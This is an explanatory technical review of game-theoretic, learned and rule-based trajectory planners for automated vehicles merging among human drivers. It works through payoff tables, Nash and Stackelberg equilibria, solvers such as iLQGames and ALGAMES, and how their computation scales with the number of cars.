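# Game-theoretic and learned trajectory planning for automated vehicles among human drivers

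## What a trajectory planner must do among human drivers

A trajectory planner is software that decides where an automated vehicle will be, and how fast it will be moving, usually over the next 4 to 8 seconds. Engineers call the vehicle they are planning for the ego vehicle. Its trajectory is a path with a time attached to every point. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023) places the planner between perception and control. Perception software turns raw sensor data into a description of the road and the traffic, the planner works out a trajectory from that description, and a controller converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

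Planning a trajectory on an empty road is mostly a matter of geometry and comfort, but other drivers make it harder because they react. A driver who sees the automated vehicle edging into the lane may brake, hold speed or close the gap, depending partly on what the vehicle does next. Researchers have taken two main approaches to this problem. A game-theoretic planner starts from a description of what each driver is trying to achieve and computes each one's best response to the others. A learned planner chooses a trajectory using a neural network trained on driving data or in simulation. Older, rule-based planners follow hand-written rules.

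Merging onto a motorway is a simple example of the difficulty. The ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres a second, with 120 metres of ramp left. A human-driven car is slightly behind it on the main carriageway. At their present speeds, the two will reach the same place at about the same time, which Crosato and colleagues call a space-sharing conflict. The ego vehicle has about six seconds to get in front, drop in behind, or brake to a stop before the lane ends.

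### What the planner receives and returns

Each time it runs, the planner in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) receives the tracks of surrounding objects over the last 2 seconds, the ego vehicle's current and past motion, the state of the traffic lights, a detailed map, the speed limits and the route. It returns a trajectory for the next 8 seconds. On the ramp, a planner of this kind has 2 seconds of the human's car approaching, the shape of the two lanes, and an instruction to continue along the main road. None of these inputs gives the human's intention, or even whether the human has noticed the ego vehicle.

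The ego vehicle follows only the first part of each 8-second plan, while the planner computes a new trajectory from fresh data. This is called receding-horizon planning. The time allowed for computing each new plan is the planning cycle, which is 100 milliseconds at ten plans a second. The experiments in *CarPlanner* (2025) run at that rate in nuPlan, a simulator that starts its scenes from recorded driving. At every step, the planner supplies a trajectory and a controller tracks it. At 20 metres a second, the ego vehicle covers 2 metres per cycle and gets about sixty new plans before the ramp ends.

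Frequent replanning lets a planner recover from many errors. If the human brakes without warning, the next plan can allow for it a tenth of a second later. But a late plan starts from out-of-date positions. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose AI models that take in images and text drive a real Toyota Corolla, which keeps rolling while they compute. The fastest model took a median of 4.9 seconds from its previous step to a new motion command, and by then the car had moved about 4 metres from where the model's latest camera image was taken. On the ramp, the car would cover 98 of the 120 metres in 4.9 seconds.

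### The frozen robot

Most planners deal with other traffic in two steps, an approach called predict-then-plan. A prediction module forecasts where a human-driven car will be at each moment over the next few seconds, and the planner then looks for a trajectory that avoids those positions. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, grant that this separation makes a system simpler to design and lets engineers evaluate each part separately. But information flows only from prediction to planning, so the forecasts reach the planner as what Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, call "unalterable moving obstacles".

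This works badly on the ramp. The forecast is that the human will keep driving at the same speed, since drivers with priority mostly do. The space in front of the human's car is then too short throughout the next six seconds, so the planner slows the ego vehicle, which gives the human no reason to make room. A tenth of a second later, the forecast and the plan are much the same, and there is another car behind the human's. The ego vehicle eventually stops at the end of the ramp to wait for a gap, although one would have opened if it had moved.

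Roboticists call this the frozen robot (or freezing robot) problem. *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020) traces the explanation to a 2010 paper by Trautman and Krause on robots that move through crowds. It attributes the problem to engineers modeling the robot and the people independently, so that as the crowd thickens the robot halts or takes needless and possibly unsafe detours. A later six-month study in a cafeteria found frequent halting and a threefold loss of safety under this independence assumption. Better forecasting does not solve the problem. Trautman and Patel note that robots still froze when researchers bounded the uncertainty of the forecasts, and the merge suggests why. The forecast may be right about what the human will do while the ego vehicle hangs back, but the planner has no model of what the human would do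 if the ego vehicle acted differently.

Other drivers' reactions matter most in dense traffic, where a merging car can't count on a natural gap soon turning up, as it can in light traffic. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) considers main-lane cars that move at about 5 metres a second with gaps that can be under 2 metres. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (Isele, 2019) covers merges where the gap is smaller than the ego vehicle, which can get in only if another driver makes room. People get others to make room by starting to move. For example, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes a car that nudges into the next lane so that the cars there slow down. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues,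 2016) had used this idea in a planner with a model of how the human will respond to each action the car might take. A follow-up, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), added small probing moves, such as inching forward at an intersection to find out whether the other driver will wait.

*Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) describes how a controller that yields to everyone, including drivers who were about to yield to it, never merges, while an overly aggressive one can crash into drivers who meant to keep going. The planner therefore needs a way to work out which drivers will yield, and game theory offers one.

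### The merge as a game

In a game-theoretic planner, a cost function scores each trajectory on progress, comfort and safety, with lower scores being better. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a fairly typical one, written as a reward with the signs reversed. It combines a penalty for trajectories that collide, another for trajectories that pass too close, a progress term and a comfort term, with adjustable weights. The collision penalty depends on both vehicles' trajectories, so neither driver can know their own cost without knowing what the other will do.

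For the merge, cut each driver's options down to two. To go is to take the disputed stretch of road first. To yield is to slow down and leave it to the other. With illustrative numbers, the costs might be these:

| | Human goes | Human yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego goes** | ego 100, human 100 | ego 0, human 3 |
| **Ego yields** | ego 3, human 0 | ego 5, human 5 |

The penalty of 100 represents a collision, or the emergency braking that just avoids one. The vehicle that gets through first receives a penalty of 0, and one that slows to let the other past receives 3. If both hold back, each receives 5, because both have lost time and it is still undecided which will go first.

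A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans from which no driver can gain by changing only his or her own. Write J(own plan, other's plan) for a driver's cost, and mark the equilibrium plans with a star. The condition is that, for each driver,

J(own\*, other\*) ≤ J(own, other\*) for every alternative plan of one's own.

*Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) states the same condition for utilities, with the inequality reversed. Two of the table's four cells are equilibria. If both drivers go, either could cut a cost of 100 to 3 by yielding, so that cell is not an equilibrium. If both yield, either could cut a cost of 5 to 0 by going, so that cell is not one either. If the ego vehicle goes and the human yields, the ego vehicle would raise its cost from 0 to 5 by yielding, and the human would raise theirs from 3 to 100 by going.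 Neither has reason to change, so this cell is an equilibrium. The cell in which the human goes and the ego vehicle yields is also an equilibrium, by the same arithmetic.

That leaves two reasonable answers, and both satisfy the Nash condition, so the condition alone does not determine which one to use. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that many driving interactions have several Nash equilibria. If the planner chooses one equilibrium while the human expects the other, the two drivers either collide or wait for each other.

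There is one more equilibrium, in which each driver chooses at random. A driver will randomise only if both options have the same expected cost. Let q be the probability that the human goes. For the ego vehicle,

- going costs 100q + 0(1 − q) = 100q
- yielding costs 3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q

These are equal when 102q = 5, so q = 5/102, or about 4.9%. The table is symmetric, so the ego vehicle goes with the same probability. Both drivers hold back in about 90% of merges, and both go in about one in 416. Each has an expected cost of 4.9, which is higher than the yielding driver's cost of 3 in the other two equilibria.

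The figure of 5/102 is also the threshold for a predict-then-plan vehicle. This planner takes q from the forecast as a given and goes only if 100q is less than 5 − 2q, which requires the forecast to put the human's chance of going below 4.9%. No sensible forecast will be that low for a driver with priority who is approaching at a steady speed, so the ego vehicle yields, and will yield again to the next car. The planner wrongly uses one value of q for both rows of the table, when a real driver's chance of going depends on which row the ego vehicle has visibly chosen.

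A Stackelberg equilibrium models that dependence by having one driver, the leader, commit first and the other, the follower, respond. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026) distinguishes Nash models, which generally put the drivers' decisions in the same stage, from Stackelberg models, which put them in order. With the ego vehicle as leader, the planner finds the human's best reply for each row of the table. If the ego vehicle commits to going, the human's best reply is to yield, with a penalty of 3 instead of 100, and the ego vehicle's penalty is 0. If it commits to yielding, the human's best reply is to go, with a penalty of 0 instead of 5, and the ego vehicle's penalty is 3. Going gives the ego vehicle the lower penalty, so it commits to going. On the road, committing means moving towards the main lane early and plainly enough for the human to notice.

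If the human is the leader instead, the human goes and the ego vehicle yields. The engineer has to assume who leads, and on a ramp the main-lane driver has priority. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) objects that the Stackelberg form gives one player an unfair advantage and can make one vehicle too aggressive and the rest too cautious. Fisac and colleagues raise the related concern that a planner that treats the human as a pure follower assumes the human can observe or exactly predict the ego vehicle's coming trajectory, which is hardly realistic beyond a very short time.

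Even a small chance of inattention can remove the leader's advantage in the table. If the human fails to respond with probability p, the ego vehicle's average penalty is 100p for going and 3 for yielding, so going is the better choice only while p is below 3%. The planner Sadigh describes allows for such inattention and waits to merge if it detects that the human is distracted.

Real merges also last longer than a single choice between two words. A dynamic game is a model in which several drivers choose motions over time and each one's cost depends on the others' choices. In the version that Fisac and colleagues set out, a state x describes both vehicles, and at each time step it changes with both drivers' controls:

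x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_ego(t), u_human(t))

The planner sums the scores from every step of the horizon. "Go" and "yield" each become a family of trajectories, and the human can change course partway through. The definitions of Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium still apply, but finding an equilibrium within a planning cycle is much harder than reading it from a four-cell table.

### The same merge in a neural network

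A learned planner can reach the same decision without a table, using a network that turns data about the scene into a trajectory. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines a recent example, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1. It takes in the four latest images from each of four cameras, a short text prompt, and 16 readings of the ego vehicle's position and heading over the past 1.6 seconds. One part of the network encodes the images, and another writes a passage of reasoning. The last part starts from a random sequence of actions and refines it in ten rounds into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second, which convert into a 6.4-second trajectory.

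The ego vehicle merges if those 64 pairs begin with firm acceleration and a curve towards the main lane, and yields if they begin with braking. The software never looks up a cost of 100 or calculates the human's best reply. Anything the network has learned about drivers making room is stored in its weights as a by-product of training. This may work very well, because a network trained on thousands of merges could respond to cues nobody thought to put in a cost function, such as the slight loss of speed when a driver lifts off the accelerator before giving way. But the network could also have learned to copy the shape of a merge without the conditions that made it safe, and an engineer who sees only the trajectory cannot tell whether it has.

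### Rule-based planners and the four criteria

Both approaches need to improve on the rule-based planner, which is simpler than either. For the merge, it might contain a single rule: enter if the gap is longer than a set number of seconds, otherwise wait. Other rule-based planners use formulas, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's speed to keep a safe distance behind the vehicle ahead. The Predictive Driver Model builds on this. As Distelzweig and colleagues describe it in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, it generates candidate trajectories at five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, along the lane's centre line and a metre to either side, and picks the one with the best score. It is a predict-then-plan method with a very crude forecast, since it assumes that every other vehicle will hold its present velocity. Its standard version cannot change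 lanes. Fixed gap thresholds are also a doubtful model of human drivers. The 2026 survey of mixed traffic cites work by Kita in which a game-theoretic model explained human merging better than such thresholds did.

Four criteria distinguish the three kinds of planner. One is computation, the time and hardware a planner needs to produce one trajectory. Slow cycles matter as much as typical ones. When a planner that usually takes 40 milliseconds takes 400, the ego vehicle follows an old plan for 8 metres of ramp. How computation grows with traffic matters equally, since two drivers with two options each make a table of four cells, and six drivers make one of 64.

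Adaptability is how well the planner handles drivers and roads its designers didn't anticipate. Some main-lane drivers open a gap as soon as they notice an indicator, and others close it. To handle both, a game-theoretic planner needs different payoffs for each type of driver, a learned planner needs similar drivers in its training data, and a rule-based planner needs another hand-written rule.

Engineers call a planner interpretable if a person can trace a trajectory back to the reasons for it and, if those reasons are bad, find what to change. If a game-theoretic planner merges too boldly, engineers can inspect its payoff table. They might find that the collision penalty should have been 1,000, which would lower the tipping point from 4.9% to 0.5%. A neural network has no such entry to correct. The written reasoning in Alpamayo 1 is an attempt to make up for this, but a readable explanation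 is useful only if it matches what actually produced the trajectory.

The last criterion, guaranteed safety, requires a proof that under stated assumptions the vehicle will stay within a fixed limit, for example that it can always stop before it hits the car in front. A good crash record is evidence of safety but not a proof. A high collision cost is not a guarantee either, because a planner that minimises expected cost will accept a small enough chance of a cost of 100 in order to save 3. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) reports that rule-based methods naturally enforce safety constraints, while learned methods lack explicit guarantees. One remedy is to check the finished trajectory separately. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how a learned model generates trajectories in the company's driverless cars and a separate onboard layer verifies them. Any safety proof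 of this kind depends on assumptions about how hard the human might brake or accelerate, and if engineers assume the worst of every driver, the ego vehicle will again be stuck waiting at the end of the ramp. *CogDrive* (2025) similarly reports that defensive planners, which prepare for several possible futures at once, have strong safety guarantees but often lack flexibility in highly interactive traffic.

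## Solving the game within the planning cycle

When the cars choose full trajectories instead of "go" or "yield", the merge game has hundreds of unknowns, and the planner has about 100 milliseconds to solve it. Methods for solving it differ most in how fast the computation grows with each extra car.

### The merge as a dynamic game

Take N vehicles and cut the next five seconds into T = 50 steps of a tenth of a second. Four numbers describe each car at each step: two coordinates, a heading and a speed. The state x(t) is the list of all 4N numbers. At every step, driver i chooses a control u_i(t), made up of an acceleration and a rate of turn, and the two-car equation of motion extends to all N drivers:

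x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_1(t), …, u_N(t)).

Each driver's cost is again a sum over the horizon:

J_i = Σ g_i(x(t), u_i(t)), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Here g_i is driver i's cost for a single step. Finally, no two cars may overlap. If each car is a circle of radius r centred at p_i(t), then for every pair of cars and every step,

‖p_i(t) − p_j(t)‖ ≥ 2r.

With two cars, the solver chooses 200 control values subject to 50 collision constraints. With four cars, it chooses 400 control values subject to 300 constraints, because each of the six pairs of cars adds 50.

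The merge table gave a collision a penalty of 100. Here the rules forbid collisions, which slightly changes the definition of equilibrium. A driver can switch only to trajectories that don't collide with the other drivers' plans. A set of plans is a generalised Nash equilibrium if no driver can gain by such a switch.

Solvers also differ in the kind of plan they compute. In an open-loop solution, each driver's plan is a fixed list of controls for the whole five seconds. In a feedback solution, each plan is a rule that gives a control for any state the cars might reach, so the human's plan can include easing off if the ego vehicle pulls ahead. Feedback solutions are closer to how people drive but usually take longer to compute. A receding-horizon planner can get much of the same benefit by solving a new open-loop game every cycle.

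All the methods below treat each driver's cost function as known. If the planner is also unsure what type of driver is in each car, it may have to solve a game for every combination of types, which multiplies the computation again.

### Hardness results

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise. His proof gives no fast way to find one. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for three players (published in full in 2009), and Chen and Deng proved the same for two.

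PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though finding it may be very hard. The standard picture is an enormous network of one-way paths that never branch. A path with a known start must end somewhere, but the end may be exponentially many steps away. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Most complexity theorists doubt that such a method exists.

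The PPAD-completeness theorem concerns the worst case as the list of options grows without limit, so it sets no minimum time for solving a game of fixed size, such as a five-second driving game. It also allows arbitrary costs, whereas driving costs are mostly smooth and cars affect each other mainly when they are close. The theorem therefore does not show that a three-car merge takes more than 100 milliseconds to solve, but it does give engineers reason not to expect a fast method that works on every game.

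Driving games are also harder than the theorem's games in one respect, because trajectories are continuous and the collision constraints are non-convex. Averaging a path in front of another car with a path behind it gives a path through the car. Nash's theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium here unless drivers randomise. Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2021) cite the hardness result in *ALGAMES* and conclude that no one can expect a polynomial-time algorithm with guaranteed convergence for constrained games of this kind. Practical planners either solve a simplified game exactly or look for a local equilibrium, in which no driver can gain from a small change to their own trajectory.

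### Dynamic programming on a grid

Dynamic programming takes the first option. The engineer divides each state variable into a limited number of values, so that every possible state becomes a cell in a grid. The solver then works backwards from the end of the horizon:

1. Give every cell a value of zero for both drivers at the end of the horizon.
2. Go back one step. For each cell, and for each action the ego vehicle could take there, find the human's best reply, counting both the immediate reward and the value of the cell it leads to.
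3. Choose the ego vehicle's best action in the light of those replies, and record both drivers' values for the cell.
4. Repeat until the present.

The calculation always finishes and needs no starting guess, so convergence isn't an issue. It searches the whole grid and produces a feedback solution, which gives an action for every cell.

The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of cars. With 20 grid points per variable and four variables per car, two cars need 20⁸ cells, or about 26 billion, and three cars need 20¹², or about 4 quadrillion. Storing one 8-byte number per cell would take 205 gigabytes for two cars and 33 petabytes for three. A computer that updated a billion cells a second would take 26 seconds per time step with two cars and 47 days with three. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a way of computing provable safety limits, also uses grids and has the same problem.

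Fisac and colleagues made the method usable by shrinking the game. Their planner has two levels. The upper level looks five seconds ahead in half-second steps and ignores most of the physics. It assumes a straight motorway with traffic at about 30 metres a second, and tracks only the distance between the two cars, their relative speed and the ego vehicle's position across the road. The resulting grid has 101 × 17 × 43, or 73,831, cells. A second version also tracks the human's position across the road, on a coarser grid of 226,800 cells. Fisac and colleagues computed the values in advance and stored them in a look-up table. The lower level uses a detailed model of the car to plan only half a second ahead, and adds the table's value for the state at the end of that half-second.

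In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, the ego vehicle accelerated and then braked behind the human's car when it used only the lower level. With the table, it changed lanes, passed and moved back in. Fisac and colleagues also tried extending the lower level's horizon to two seconds and starting it from several initial guesses, but it still failed to overtake and no longer ran in real time. They attribute the failure to the lower level's assumption that the human knows the ego vehicle's trajectory seconds in advance. The upper level is also a Stackelberg game with the ego vehicle as leader, but in that game the human sees only the ego vehicle's action for the current half-second.

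The smaller game needs a different table for each road layout. The method handles only two cars because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Parallel hardware can update all the cells within a time step at once, since they don't depend on each other, but the cells still have to be stored.

### Iterative best response

Iterative best response avoids the grid by turning the game into a series of ordinary planning problems. The planner starts with a guessed trajectory for each vehicle. It holds the human's trajectory fixed and finds the ego vehicle's best one, then holds that fixed and finds the human's best one. It repeats these two steps until neither trajectory changes. If the loop stops, each trajectory is a best response to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is local if each search covers only nearby trajectories.

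The loop may never stop. If both drivers in the merge table start with "go" and update at the same moment, they both switch to "yield", then back to "go", and so on. Updating the drivers in turn stops the loop, but then who goes first depends on the order in which the software happens to update them. If the ego vehicle updates first, it yields, and the human's best reply is to keep going. If the human updates first, the roles are reversed.

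With continuous trajectories, the loop can also be slow. If each driver's best response moves by 0.9 metres for every metre that the other driver's plan moves, an error in the starting guess is multiplied by 0.81 each round. Reducing the error to a ten-thousandth of its original size then takes 44 rounds, each with a trajectory optimisation for every driver. If the response were 1.1 metres, the error would grow. The loop is therefore slowest, or fails, in merges where drivers respond strongly to each other, which is also where a game-theoretic planner is most needed.

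Le Cleac'h and colleagues note that theory guarantees convergence only under extremely restrictive conditions. A single round takes little computation, since the amount grows only in proportion to the number of cars. But in their comparison, their solver, ALGAMES, reached the same accuracy 4 to 10 times faster.

Fisac and colleagues use this loop in their lower level. They also tried adding a term to account for how the human's response would change with the ego vehicle's plan. The term required a lot of computation, and in a difficult merge it made the ego vehicle cut in before passing the human's car, causing a simulated collision. BIBeR, the planner in *Driving is a Game*, combines the same loop with learned models.

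### Newton-type solvers

Newton's method finds where a curve crosses zero by drawing a tangent, jumping to the point where the tangent crosses zero, and repeating. Newton-type game solvers similarly replace the game with an approximation that is easy to solve, move all the drivers' plans at once towards its solution, and approximate again.

Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, introduced a solver of this type that researchers now call iLQGames. Each round has four steps:

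1. Simulate all the cars forward under their current strategies.
2. Around the resulting trajectory, approximate the dynamics as linear and each driver's cost as quadratic.
3. Solve this simpler game exactly, working backwards in time through a set of matrix equations known as coupled Riccati equations.
4. Move part of the way towards the new strategies.

The strategies have the form

u_i(t) = û_i(t) − P_i(t) δx(t) − η α_i(t).

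Here û_i is the driver's current control, δx is the cars' deviation from the simulated trajectory, and P_i is a matrix that sets how strongly the driver reacts to that deviation. The last term is a correction, α_i, scaled by a step size η between 0 and 1. Taking the full correction often made the solver diverge, because the approximation is accurate only near the current trajectory. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that a small fixed step, such as 0.01, typically worked.

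With a single driver, the software can choose η by checking that the cost has fallen. This check doesn't work in a game, because a step that lowers the ego vehicle's cost may raise the human's. iLQGames therefore isn't guaranteed to converge from an arbitrary starting guess. When it does converge, it finds an equilibrium of the final approximation, which may not be a local equilibrium of the original game because the approximation leaves out some of the ways one driver's controls affect another's cost.

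In practice the method converged most of the time. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues simulated three people changing places in a narrow hallway, from 500 random starting guesses. Six runs failed to converge and had to be redone. Nearly all the others fell into a few patterns, which differed in who made room for whom. In five outliers, people passed within half a metre of each other, although the cost functions penalised any distance under a metre. As with iterative best response, the starting guess determined which equilibrium the method reached.

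iLQGames discourages collisions with a large cost, and an engineer has to tune its weight. If the weight is too small the cars overlap, and if it is too large the solver slows down. Le Cleac'h and colleagues designed ALGAMES to adjust the weight automatically. For each driver, it forms a function called an augmented Lagrangian:

L_i = J_i + μ_i·D + λ·C + ½ρ‖C‖².

D measures how far the trajectory departs from the laws of motion, and C measures how far it violates the limits on collisions and road edges. The multipliers μ_i and λ weight these violations. The last term is an extra penalty with weight ρ, which the solver switches off for limits that the trajectory satisfies with a margin.

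At an equilibrium, no driver can lower L_i with a small change of trajectory, so its slope is zero. ALGAMES collects these zero-slope conditions for all the drivers, together with D = 0, into one system of equations, G(y) = 0. The list y contains every trajectory, every control and the multipliers μ_i. A Newton step changes y by

δy = −H⁻¹G,

where H is the matrix of derivatives of G. When the Newton steps have converged, the solver raises the price of any limit that the cars still break, multiplies ρ by 10 and begins another round.

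The drivers' costs conflict, but the size of G is a single number that all the drivers share, so ALGAMES can shorten any step that fails to reduce it. Each round therefore converges locally, meaning that it reaches a solution if it starts close enough to one. The procedure as a whole is not guaranteed to converge from a distant start.

Le Cleac'h and colleagues simulated 1,000 ramp merges with three cars, varying the starting positions slightly. ALGAMES converged in 99.5% of them and took less than 200 milliseconds in 96%. iLQGames failed in three cases, compared with five for ALGAMES, but it was slower, averaging 350 milliseconds rather than 110. ALGAMES's failures typically began with a poor initial guess. The solver first assumes that every car coasts, so in that guess a faster car may pass through the one in front, and sometimes the solver can't separate them afterwards.

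Le Cleac'h and colleagues also tested whether the game prevents the frozen robot problem on a crowded motorway. In 100 simulated merges, a predict-then-plan controller got stuck waiting for all the traffic to pass in 85%, while a car using ALGAMES merged into the traffic in 96%. This is strong evidence that the game helps when other drivers behave as the model assumes, but software drove every car. ALGAMES also applies the same penalty to both drivers for breaking a shared collision limit. Le Cleac'h and colleagues describe this as a kind of fairness, but a human who has priority may disagree.

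Two further experiments tested what happens when the assumptions fail. In one, two cars ran ALGAMES separately from different starting guesses. Their predictions differed in about a third of 100 merges, but in only two after some replanning. In *ALGAMES*, an earlier version of the paper, Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2019) simulated a pedestrian who walked more slowly than the planner assumed and ignored the cars. The planner never corrected its estimate of the pedestrian's aims, but the car slowed down and steered around the pedestrian because each new plan started from the pedestrian's actual position.

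### How the work grows with each car

One Newton step in ALGAMES takes on the order of T × N³ operations for N players and T time steps. Le Cleac'h and colleagues write this as O(NM³), with M for players and N for time steps. The cubic term comes from the linear equations the solver solves at each time step. Doubling the number of cars doubles the number of unknowns in these equations, so solving them takes about eight times as long.

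Going from two cars to four should therefore multiply the time by 8. These are the mean times that Le Cleac'h and colleagues measured for a five-second horizon, in milliseconds:

| | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicted by T × N³, starting from 38** | 38 | 128 | 304 |
| **ALGAMES, ramp merge** | 38 | 89 | 860 |
| **iLQGames, ramp merge** | 104 | 197 | 705 |
| **ALGAMES, intersection** | 50 | 116 | 509 |
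| **iLQGames, intersection** | 752 | 362 | 1,905 |

In the ramp merge, ALGAMES slowed by a factor of 23, and almost all of the slowdown beyond the formula's prediction came with the fourth car. The formula covers only one Newton step, and the total time also depends on how many steps the solver needs. That number stays roughly constant as the game grows only if the starting guess is close to a solution. A guess in which four cars coast towards the same stretch of road is probably much worse than one with three cars, with more collision limits active at once.

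The results for iLQGames are less regular. *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (2019) describes the computation in such solvers as linear in the time horizon and cubic in both the number of players and the size of the state. Each extra car also enlarges the state, so doubling the number of cars could make solving take up to 64 times as long. The measured increase in the ramp merge was about sevenfold. In the intersection, the two-player game took longer than the three-player one because Le Cleac'h and colleagues had to raise the collision weight to make the solver meet the limits.

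All of these timings are several years old. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues ran their own tests of iLQGames on a single thread of a 2017 MacBook Pro, and Le Cleac'h and colleagues do not state their hardware. A modern processor would reduce every timing in the table, but it would not let the planners handle many more cars. When computation time grows with the cube of the number of cars, a computer ten times as fast can handle only 2.15 times as many cars in the same time. On the 20-point grid, a single extra car multiplies the computation by 160,000.

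### Warm starts and missed deadlines

A planner that runs ten times a second rarely needs to solve a game from scratch. In a tenth of a second, the cars usually move roughly as expected, so the previous solution is close to the new one. Starting from the previous solution is called a warm start. Newton-type methods converge fastest near a solution, so a few steps may be enough.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues needed just under 250 milliseconds, or about two and a half planning cycles, to solve a game between two cars and a pedestrian from scratch. They then tested the solver on a small wheeled robot crossing a room where two people were walking. With warm starts, it solved each new game in under 50 milliseconds, though the warm start doesn't account for all of the improvement because the two games differ. For comparison, they cite an earlier racing planner based on iterative best response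 that produced two plans a second.

ALGAMES sped up even more. When Le Cleac'h and colleagues ran it continuously in the three-car ramp merge, it took a mean of 14 milliseconds per plan, compared with 89 in the table. Part of the reduction comes from planning three seconds ahead instead of five, but if the work is proportional to the length of the horizon, that would only reduce the time to about 53 milliseconds. Warm starts probably explain most of the rest, although Le Cleac'h and colleagues did not measure their effect separately.

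The standard deviation of the solve time was 72 milliseconds, five times the mean. Solve times cannot be negative, so a spread that wide must come from occasional very slow solves. For example, if 99 solves in 100 took 7 milliseconds and the other took 730, the mean would be 14 and the standard deviation 72. The real distribution may differ. The ego vehicle gets about sixty plans on the ramp, so if solve times followed this example and the slow ones came at random, there would be a 45% chance of at least one slow solve during the merge. The vehicle would then follow an old plan for more than seven cycles.

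A planner can stop the solver at the deadline, but the unfinished plan may be unusable. ALGAMES treats the cars' positions and controls as separate unknowns that match only once the solver has converged, so an unfinished plan may be impossible to drive. iLQGames simulates the cars in every iteration, so an unfinished plan is drivable but may still end in a collision. In either case, the planner needs a fallback, such as the rest of the previous plan or a simple braking manoeuvre.

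### Leaving cars out of the game

If most of the computation comes from the number of players, the obvious remedy is to have fewer. *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning* (Qiu, Ouano et al., 2025) trains a neural network to choose which players to include. The network takes in the last second of everyone's movements and gives each road user a score between 0 and 1. The planner then solves the game with only those who score above 0.5. Training penalizes the network for each player it includes and for raising the ego agent's cost, so it learns to keep only the players who matter to the plan.

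This typically removed 50% to 75% of the players. In simulations with ten agents, the average game had 2.75 players, including the ego agent. Under cubic growth, each solver step would then take about a fiftieth of the time, although Qiu and colleagues don't report solve times. The ego agent's average minimum distance to other agents fell from 0.57 metres in the full game to 0.50 metres in the smaller one. The network did little better than the much simpler rule of including every agent within 1.5 metres, which gave an average minimum distance of 0.48 metres. The difference between the two is smaller than the standard error.

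The agents in these tests were points that could accelerate in any direction within a square seven metres across, and the real-world data came from pedestrians, not cars. On a motorway, the most important player may be a fast car far behind, and a selection network is not guaranteed to select it.

Liu, Wan and colleagues use a rule to choose which road users to include in the game in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). At an intersection, the ego vehicle's first-level neighbours are the road users whose paths cross its own. Second-level neighbours have paths that cross those of the first level, and so on. The planner includes as many levels as it has time for. It also groups road users on parallel paths, such as several pedestrians on one crossing, and represents each group by the member most likely to conflict with the ego vehicle. In one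 example with 26 road users, this reduces the game to four players. If each can only go or yield, the payoff table shrinks from 67 million cells to 16.

Including the second level can reveal that a first-level neighbour is stuck. For example, a car with priority over the ego vehicle may be waiting for a pedestrian. If the planner considers each road user separately, it yields to the car and both vehicles stand still. If it includes the pedestrian in the game, it can predict that the car won't move yet, so the ego vehicle goes first.

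Liu and colleagues reduce the computation further by splitting the game. If two first-level neighbours have no connection except through the ego vehicle, the planner solves a separate game for each and follows the more cautious answer. In one case, a six-player game with 64 cells becomes two three-player games and a two-player game, with 20 cells in total. In simulated intersections with nine or ten vehicles, the planner decided in under 10 milliseconds.

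That is easily fast enough, but the output is a one-word decision such as "go", which another planner has to turn into a trajectory. The method also needs every road user's intended path in advance. Liu and colleagues prove that leaving out distant road users keeps the ego vehicle safe, but their proof assumes that the payoffs make the equilibrium safe, and choosing such payoffs is the hard part. When they scored only obedience to the right-of-way rules, the ego vehicle hit a simulated car that broke those rules.

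### Potential games and nested search

Another shortcut keeps all the players but restricts their costs so that the game is a potential game. In such a game, a single function F changes by the same amount as a driver's cost whenever that driver alone changes plan. The merge table is a potential game, with F equal to 97 if both drivers go, 5 if both yield and 0 if exactly one goes. If both are going and either driver switches to yielding, that driver's cost falls from 100 to 3, and F also falls by 97. The two cells where F is lowest are the table's two non-random equilibria.

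A planner can therefore find an equilibrium by minimising F, which is an ordinary optimisation problem. Updating the drivers in turn had to stop in the merge table because every change lowered F. But minimising F does not determine which car should go first, because F is 0 at both equilibria. An optimiser that starts near one equilibrium will usually stay there, even in a larger game where the other is better.

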